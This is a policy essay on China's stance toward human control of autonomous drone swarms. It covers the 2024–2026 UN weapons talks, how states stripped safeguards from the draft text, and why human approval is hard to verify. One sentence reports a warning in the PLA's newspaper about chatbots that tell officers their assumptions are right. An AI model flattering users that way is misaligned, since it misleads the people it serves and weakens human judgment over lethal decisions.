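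The Lima statement is poor evidence of how China will treat conventional drones, because its promise about nuclear weapons was fairly easy to make. A top leader decides on nuclear use once and doesn't want to hand that power to anyone, let alone a program. But a swarm operator may face dozens of small decisions within minutes, and delegating them is much of the reason to have a swarm. The statement also wouldn't prevent a swarm from accidentally causing a nuclear crisis, for instance by destroying nuclear missile launchers it had mistaken for conventional ones.

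A year later, in December 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. China must have abstained, because RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, and China isn't among the nine opponents. Abstaining is compatible with China's commitment in Lima, since command systems include sensors, warning software and radio networks as well as the final decision. But it suggests that the commitment covers only the final decision and not the systems that inform it. The United States, which had made the same commitment in Lima, voted against the resolution.

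### Official statements since 2025

China's more recent papers are vaguer than its 2022 paper. In April 2025, China answered a UN request for views on military AI with a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application*, which opens with the observation that AI has reshaped "future combat paradigms" and calls for consensus through dialogue.

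The working paper of November 2025 covers the whole CCW and has more words on clearing landmines than on autonomous weapons. China supports a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and wants the expert talks to make substantive progress as soon as possible. The paper omits the five features, the two categories and the demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China refers to its 2021 paper as its proposal for regulating military AI, so the omission isn't a retreat. But the 2025 paper doesn't show whether China still stood by its 2022 test.

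The Defense Ministry speaks for the armed forces, and it has used firmer language than the UN papers, which come from diplomats. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* quotes ministry spokesman Wu Qian as saying that China wanted to seek consensus with other countries on norms that would keep weapon systems under human control forever. Wu was describing the aim of international cooperation, not a rule that PLA operators follow.

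A CCW conference met in November 2026, after China's refusal in A Coruña earlier that year. The conference left open whether any future measures would be binding, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Loophole or workable line

Critics think China wrote its definition to exclude its own weapons. Kania argued in 2018 that a ban on weapons with the five features could be symbolic and implicitly legitimize all others, including fully autonomous weapons that can distinguish between targets or be shut down. The PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This is much broader than the definition China's diplomats gave, and it covers the kind of weapon that worries other countries.

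Kania also suggested that China might support a ban to put pressure on the United States, where public opinion has more influence over the military, while keeping its own freedom of action. In her account, the PLA treats international law partly as "legal warfare", a way to restrict and discredit an opponent. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, similarly thought in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that China submitted the 2021 paper to present itself as a responsible power.

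China's voting record fits only part of this theory. China abstained on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 countries supported and the United States opposed. Voting yes would have been an easy way to embarrass Washington, if that were its main aim. The abstention looks more like an attempt to keep its options open than an attempt to win good publicity.

Chinese officials describe the same definition as a practical way to reach an agreement. In the 2022 paper, they argue that the technology has civilian and military uses, that talks become harder as their subject widens, and that the CCW was never meant to ban all conventional weapons. They also say that a weapon with autonomy at some steps of an attack need not be indiscriminate, so a general ban could deprive countries of legitimate defenses. In *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), the state newspaper China Daily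 presented the earlier paper as an effort to prevent an AI arms race.

Parts of this defense are good. Target assignment and navigation don't need a ban, and interceptors that shoot down missiles save lives. The blinding-laser protocol shows that a narrow ban can succeed where a broad one would have found no support. Other countries' proposals also have gaps. According to Reaching Critical Will, some would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. A commander who launched a swarm that later lost its communications link could claim that it was still under a responsible chain of command.

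But the comparison with lasers also shows the weakness of China's ban. Engineers could build blinding lasers, and soldiers might have wanted them. Hardly anyone would want a drone that can't be stopped, attacks regardless of target and develops unforeseen abilities, so countries would give up almost nothing by banning it.

The officials' case therefore depends on the acceptable category, where China does demand human control, the ability to suspend the weapons at any time, and compliance with the law. Kania gave a reason to take this demand seriously: the PLA values central control and is reluctant to trust even its own officers with much autonomy. She thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, but she based this partly on how unreliable AI was in 2018, and that part of her argument is weaker now.

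Judging by its text, the ban would leave every known Chinese swarm program untouched, so the critics are right about its effect. Their argument about intent is weaker, because a cautious government that sincerely wanted an agreement might also start with a narrow ban. China could make its sincerity much easier to judge by stating publicly that a swarm must stop attacking when it loses contact with its operator, a requirement its 2022 paper already implies.

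## Arms-control talks and the problem of verification

An international rule could require swarms to stop attacking when their operators can no longer reach them, a commitment China has never plainly made. On September 4, 2026, after years of talks, an expert group under the CCW agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. The group works by consensus, so China accepted the text. It calls for human control but gives governments a lot of freedom to define it. In November, a review conference extended the drafting until 2028 without promising a treaty. Even a much stronger rule would be hard to verify, because the step at which a person approves a strike may exist only in software.

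### What a rule would have to cover

In the earlier example, a commander sends thirty drones into a valley to look for missile launchers. A ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate would prohibit the mission if the drones' target recognition was untested, and a ban on attacking people directly would keep infantry off the target list. But neither ban would affect a well-tested swarm that looks only for launchers. The safety of anyone else in the valley would depend on limits on what the drones may attack, how large an area they may search, how long they may search it, and how many strikes they may make before a person decides again. The limit on strikes matters more for a swarm than for a single attack drone, which can usually strike only once.

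The commander also needs a way to stop the attack. Because jamming can block a stop command, the rule would have to state what the drones do when they lose their link. For example, it might let them finish approved strikes but forbid them to choose new targets.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), came fairly close to this. Under the draft, states "should" limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. They should also ensure timely deactivation "and/or" build in a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of that "and/or", a swarm without a radio could comply by shutting itself down after an hour, even though it could still attack a bus that arrived after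 ten minutes.

A rule also needs a definition that covers the right swarms. The agreed text excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Delegates asked what choosing a "specific group of targets" meant. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that personnel must have picked the group themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects to attack, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon.

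This line is sensible for swarms. An officer who circles six launchers on a photograph and lets the drones divide them up has delegated only target assignment, while one who orders attacks on "any launchers in the valley" has delegated much more. The chair added that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, so it would still cover a swarm with an optional autonomous mode even if the swarm's main purpose were different. But the chair gave these explanations orally, and later negotiators might not follow them.

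### How states weakened the text

In November 2024, a draft would have prohibited using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the draft described such control as "needed" to comply with the law but no longer prohibited weapons that lacked it.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made the next cut on September 3, 2026, the day before the group finished. He removed a paragraph about making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that can't comply with the law of war. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, records his explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted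 the deletion. The deletion suits any government that, like China in 2018, would restrict the use of these weapons but not their production.

American and Russian diplomats then reworked the text during the final 15 hours, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), one of several summaries of a *Washington Post* investigation. They removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also removed a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets.

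| Subject | Earlier drafts | Agreed text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use without human control | Prohibited (2024) | No separate prohibition |
| Human review of AI-selected targets | Required | Deleted |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Required | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Deleted |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
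| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Human intervention if significant | Left for later talks |
| Limits on an operation | Targets, duration, area, number of engagements | Scale, targets, duration, area |
| Stopping an attack | Timely deactivation or self-deactivation | Deactivation where feasible |

The deleted review of targets was probably the biggest loss for swarms, because it would have put a person between the software's choice of a target and the strike. Without it, an officer who launches a swarm and watches a map could claim to be exercising control. Italy's delegate noted approvingly that the agreed text allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control at every phase.

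A PLA commander could also use the words "where feasible" to argue that stopping the drones wasn't feasible once the enemy had jammed them, which is when the duty to stop them matters most. The reported list of limits omits the number of engagements, although "scale" might include it.

The rule that only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters seems to have been dropped on the last evening of the talks. Turkey's delegate still referred to a paragraph about mission parameters that afternoon, but a week later France listed the subject among those missing from the report. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegates to keep the rule. Without it, a swarm that found no launchers might widen its own search or start attacking supply trucks.

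The American delegation said its edits were meant to state existing law accurately and to separate legal duties from good practice, partly because countries belong to different treaties. That is a reasonable concern about a sentence on what states "must" do, but it doesn't explain why human review of targets couldn't remain as recommended practice.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia held up the meeting with a procedural dispute over the rights of observers. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure.

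The United States proposed a non-binding instrument, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that governments could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce risks to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft treaty protocol that year. A compromise proposal allowed until 2028 for a protocol, with 15 days of talks a year.

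By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In August, the campaign had counted more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The two counts measure slightly different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how many governments changed their minds in those three months. Under the consensus rule, the number of supporters couldn't decide the matter.

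*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter account that plainly favors a treaty, describes how the wording changed over the last night. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then dropped the protocol and offered "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

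The experts will now meet for ten days a year and report to the convention's members in 2028. They must also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This is some progress, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself, while the previous mandate covered only the "elements" of one. But China, Russia and the United States could each still block a binding version in 2028. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

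### What China did

Accounts of the conference barely mention China. Løvold attributes no objection to China, and CNA blames opposition from big arms producers "like the US and Russia", a phrase that doesn't exclude others. The decisive meetings were closed and the final document doesn't name the objectors, so China may have resisted some of the wording in private, though no public evidence shows that it did.

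China's most useful statement came at a preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, China's delegate welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, and hoped that "consensus-based negotiations" would produce a "mutually acceptable mandate". The delegate was referring to negotiations on the mandate for further talks, and did not call for negotiations on a treaty. China sided with neither Austria and South Africa, which called for treaty negotiations at the same meeting, nor Russia, which saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

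China again took a middle position in New York, abstaining on October 29 when the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the convention's members to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against.

A year earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had said that China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In 2018 China had called for negotiating a ban on use and had not set that condition, so its position seems to have become more cautious. Whether China counts as a supporter of a binding instrument depends on how seriously one takes the condition, and China can decide for itself when it is met.

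China also had little reason to object openly while the United States and Russia were doing so. It could accept whatever provisions survived, avoid the blame and keep its programs unrestricted. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, publicized the Americans' part. It repeated the *Post*'s findings about the deleted safeguards, including experts' warnings about machines that make life-and-death decisions without human control, but didn't mention China's own position. If the United States and Russia dropped their objections, China would have to show whether it wants a treaty.

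### Why inspectors can't see the approval step

Arms control works best for weapons that are large, slow to build and easy to count. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, satellites photographed missile silos and inspectors checked how many warheads some of the missiles carried. Inspectors could also count swarm launchers, but they couldn't tell from the count whether a person approves the strikes.

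If China let an inspector open one of the drones, the inspector would find a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead. The human approval step might be one setting that tells the computer to wait for an operator's message before it arms the warhead. Technicians could leave the setting on for the inspection and switch it off that night, perhaps through the same cable they use to load maps, without changing how the drone looks.

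Examining a drone's hardware can sometimes rule out human control after launch. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back. Hardware can't confirm human control, because an antenna shows only that an operator could reach the drone, not that the drone needs the operator's approval to attack.

Inspectors might instead ask to read the approved software and compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Later they could compare that fingerprint with the software on a random sample of drones. But a drone could be programmed to report a false fingerprint, so the inspectors would need a secure chip that both sides trusted. China would also have to open the software of a frontline weapon to its rivals. States with much less to hide have already resisted that idea. Turkey accepted the September text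 on the understanding that it would not have to share source code or training data.

A flight test is more promising. Inspectors could jam a swarm over a test range and watch whether the drones turn back or dive at new targets. But the software may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. An army could do something similar, or load different software after the inspectors left.

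It is also hard to determine after an attack whether a person reviewed the target. Chemical weapons leave traces in soil and blood, but a drone leaves the same crater whether an officer studied the target for a minute or nobody looked at it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no inspectorate to investigate.

### What the proposed remedies would catch

Logs would be the best evidence of what an operator did. For each strike, the system could record the image, the software's label, the time of approval and the state of the radio link. If 200 drones attacked 50 targets, the log would show whether the operator had looked at each target for ten seconds or approved all of them in one second. It would also show which officer had widened the search area.

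A log kept at the command vehicle stops receiving information when the link fails. The drones could keep recording, but most of their computers would explode with them. Investigators could read the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone, but the PLA could easily encrypt its own. The PLA would also own the logs and could falsify them. China could publish a fingerprint of each day's log without revealing its contents, which would let investigators detect later changes but not entries that were false when they were made.

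Legal reviews take place before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. In a March statement, Stop Killer Robots (2026) stressed that this is already a legal obligation. China is a party to the protocol, and the United States reviews its weapons even though it is not a party.

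A good review would show whether a swarm confuses fuel trucks with launchers, and the reviewers could refuse to approve one that keeps choosing targets after link loss. But they have to review the swarm as its operators will use it, and a swarm with three approval settings, four responses to link loss and ten target profiles has 120 combinations to review. Each update to the recognition software then makes some of the results out of date. France and the United States both said in September that the experts still had to work out how to handle modified weapons. Each government also does its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, so a review can restrain a conscientious army and still not reassure neighboring countries.

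Limits on numbers are easier to check but address the problem only indirectly. A ceiling on launch trucks would restrict how many drones China could send at once. A ceiling on drones per swarm would be weaker, since China could fly two swarms of 100 and let them exchange targets. A limit of 20 drones per operator would force an army to find ten operators for 200 drones, but an observer outside the command vehicle couldn't count the operators or tell whether they were supervising the drones.

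Limits on targets are more useful, and attacks would provide some evidence of violations. If a state promised to use autonomous weapons only against warships but its drones repeatedly hit groups of soldiers, other governments would have good reason to suspect a breach. A single strike on a bus would be much weaker evidence, because it might be a mistake or a person might have approved it. Physical limits can also help. A drone with a 30-minute battery and a top speed of 20 meters per second can fly at most 36 kilometers, regardless of its software. An inspector could measure the battery, but the owner could later fit a larger one.

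Incident reporting would mainly catch failures that outsiders could see. The December 2025 draft asked states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate the law, which meant the PLA would investigate itself. It might report a drone that crashed into a fishing boat during an exercise, especially if the crew had filmed it. It would have little reason to report an autonomous strike that hit the right target, though such a strike would be just as important to anyone trying to learn who makes lethal decisions.

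A technical lock might add more than any of these measures. Nuclear weapons have long used coded locks to prevent unauthorized use, and a drone's warhead could require a fresh code from the operator for each target. Inspectors could physically examine the lock. If jamming blocked the code, the warhead would not arm. A government that wanted to cheat could load all the codes before takeoff, so the lock would work best against accidents and officers who exceed their orders.

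In a war, the other side would probably learn the most about whether people control a Chinese swarm's attacks. Taiwanese or American forces would jam the swarm to defend themselves and see whether it kept attacking. Even then, they might struggle to distinguish drones choosing new targets from drones finishing strikes a person had approved. But if the drones hit vehicles that had arrived only after the jamming began, nobody could have picked those vehicles beforehand. The evidence would come too late to prevent the first attacks, though it might still influence how both sides behaved afterward.

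Some treaties work reasonably well without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has 111 members and no inspectors, and no army is known to have fielded such lasers widely. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. A rule requiring human approval has something in common with both, since commanders have their own reasons to want control of their weapons, but a state that cheated could gain a real advantage and would be hard to catch.

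### US policy

No U.S. law or policy bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop for every strike. The main rules are in a Defense Department directive that the Biden administration revised in 2023. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, so an American swarm that those officials had approved could attack targets no person had seen.

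The directive's original 2012 version did address link loss, requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select and attack new targets after losing communications. The rule didn't apply to weapons that officials had approved as fully autonomous. Still, it is close to the rule missing from China's public papers, and it shows that a large military can publish such a rule without giving away secrets.

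US policy may be changing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by late September. According to the *Post*, several safeguards that American diplomats removed in Geneva resembled provisions in the 2023 directive. The administration may have been about to drop those provisions at home, or it may have been willing to follow such rules but didn't want other countries to hold it to them. The new directive should show which explanation is right.

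### The race argument

Some American strategists think restraint is unsafe while China builds swarms. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it did not expect Russia or China to keep their promises. It still held that judging proportionality remains a human commander's job and that people must answer for how these weapons behave.

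The military argument for autonomy is strongest for a war over Taiwan. If both sides jam heavily, a swarm may have to keep operating after it loses its link in order to sink ships. Waiting for human approval may also slow an army down. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese writers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human control, and that some Americans call this "hyperwar". 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stay out of a treaty protocol, it will bind Japan while leaving its neighbors' weapons unregulated.

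Armies can arguably build swarms without giving up human approval. Ukrainian crews already let software divide an attack among drones after an operator has ordered it. For slower targets, approval takes a few seconds and some extra staff. Even approving 200 strikes within a minute would take 34 operators, whom an army could spare for a battle that might decide a war. Jamming is a harder problem because it can make approval impossible regardless of the number of operators.

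A rule could permit autonomous attacks on warships in a closed stretch of sea during an invasion, since warships are military by nature and few civilian vessels would remain. The same rule could forbid a swarm that has lost contact with its operators from searching a city for trucks. Defenders would keep much of the military benefit where they need it most. Critics would reasonably answer that some civilian ships may be trapped in the strait, and that armies tend to stretch exceptions. But this disagreement is narrower than one between a complete ban and no limits.

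The race argument also depends on what China is doing. There is strong evidence that it is developing swarms, but hardly any that it has decided to let them kill without approval. If American planners assume it has and remove their own approval step, Chinese planners can cite that decision to justify removing theirs. CNAS (2022), a commentary based partly on talks with retired Chinese military leaders, found that neither side trusted the other on the risks of military AI. That distrust makes this kind of mutual escalation fairly plausible.

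Speed can also hurt the side that has it. An analysis in *China-US Focus*, a Hong Kong-based website on relations between the two countries, warns that rapid AI-assisted decisions could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that commanders can't contain. It recommends better channels for communication and crisis management. If a Chinese swarm mistakenly attacked an American ship, Beijing would have a strong interest in being able to stop the other drones and prove that it hadn't ordered the attack.

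The race argument is therefore a good reason not to limit the number of American or Taiwanese drones unilaterally, but a much weaker reason to give up human approval when an operator has time and a working link.

### Steps that Washington and Beijing could take

The most obvious starting point for talks is the 2024 understanding that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests that Trump and Xi extend it to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it. This wouldn't directly affect conventional swarms, but it would give officials practice with a similar problem, since human control of a nuclear launch also depends partly on procedures that outsiders can't see.

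Jeong and Yeo (2025) propose in *Preventing Blind Trust* that the two armies cooperate on the danger of officers relying too heavily on military AI. This may be one of the easier subjects for them to discuss. PLA Daily has already warned about chatbots that tell officers their assumptions are right, and neither army wants its operators to approve bad targets. The armies could compare how they train people to reject a recommendation, and neither would have to reveal how its weapons work.

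Unofficial talks have gone further than official ones. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, to which Sisson contributed, was written by American and Chinese members of a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019. The dialogue also led to two glossaries of AI terms, one by each side, which Brookings presents as a way to understand precisely what the other side means. The glossaries are useful for discussing swarms because the two countries define autonomy differently. China's 2022 paper calls a weapon autonomous only if no human intervenes during the whole task, while the definition in the American directive depends on who selects and engages the target, so an American and a Chinese officer could truthfully disagree about whether the same swarm is autonomous.

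In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented the views of one American and one Chinese author on steps their countries could take around acceptable uses of AI in national security. Neither author can commit a government, but experts on both sides evidently think the two countries could take practical steps on human control, even though their diplomats have not agreed on a treaty.

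A useful first step would be for each government to declare publicly that its swarms will not choose new targets on land after losing contact with their operators. The two militaries could also warn each other before large swarm exercises near Taiwan and agree on whom to call if drones stray, perhaps by building on their 2014 rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Neither side could fully verify the other's promise. But for the promise to mean anything, each would have to write it into its own orders and software, and an officer or engineer later told to remove it would at least know that the order contradicted the government's public statement.
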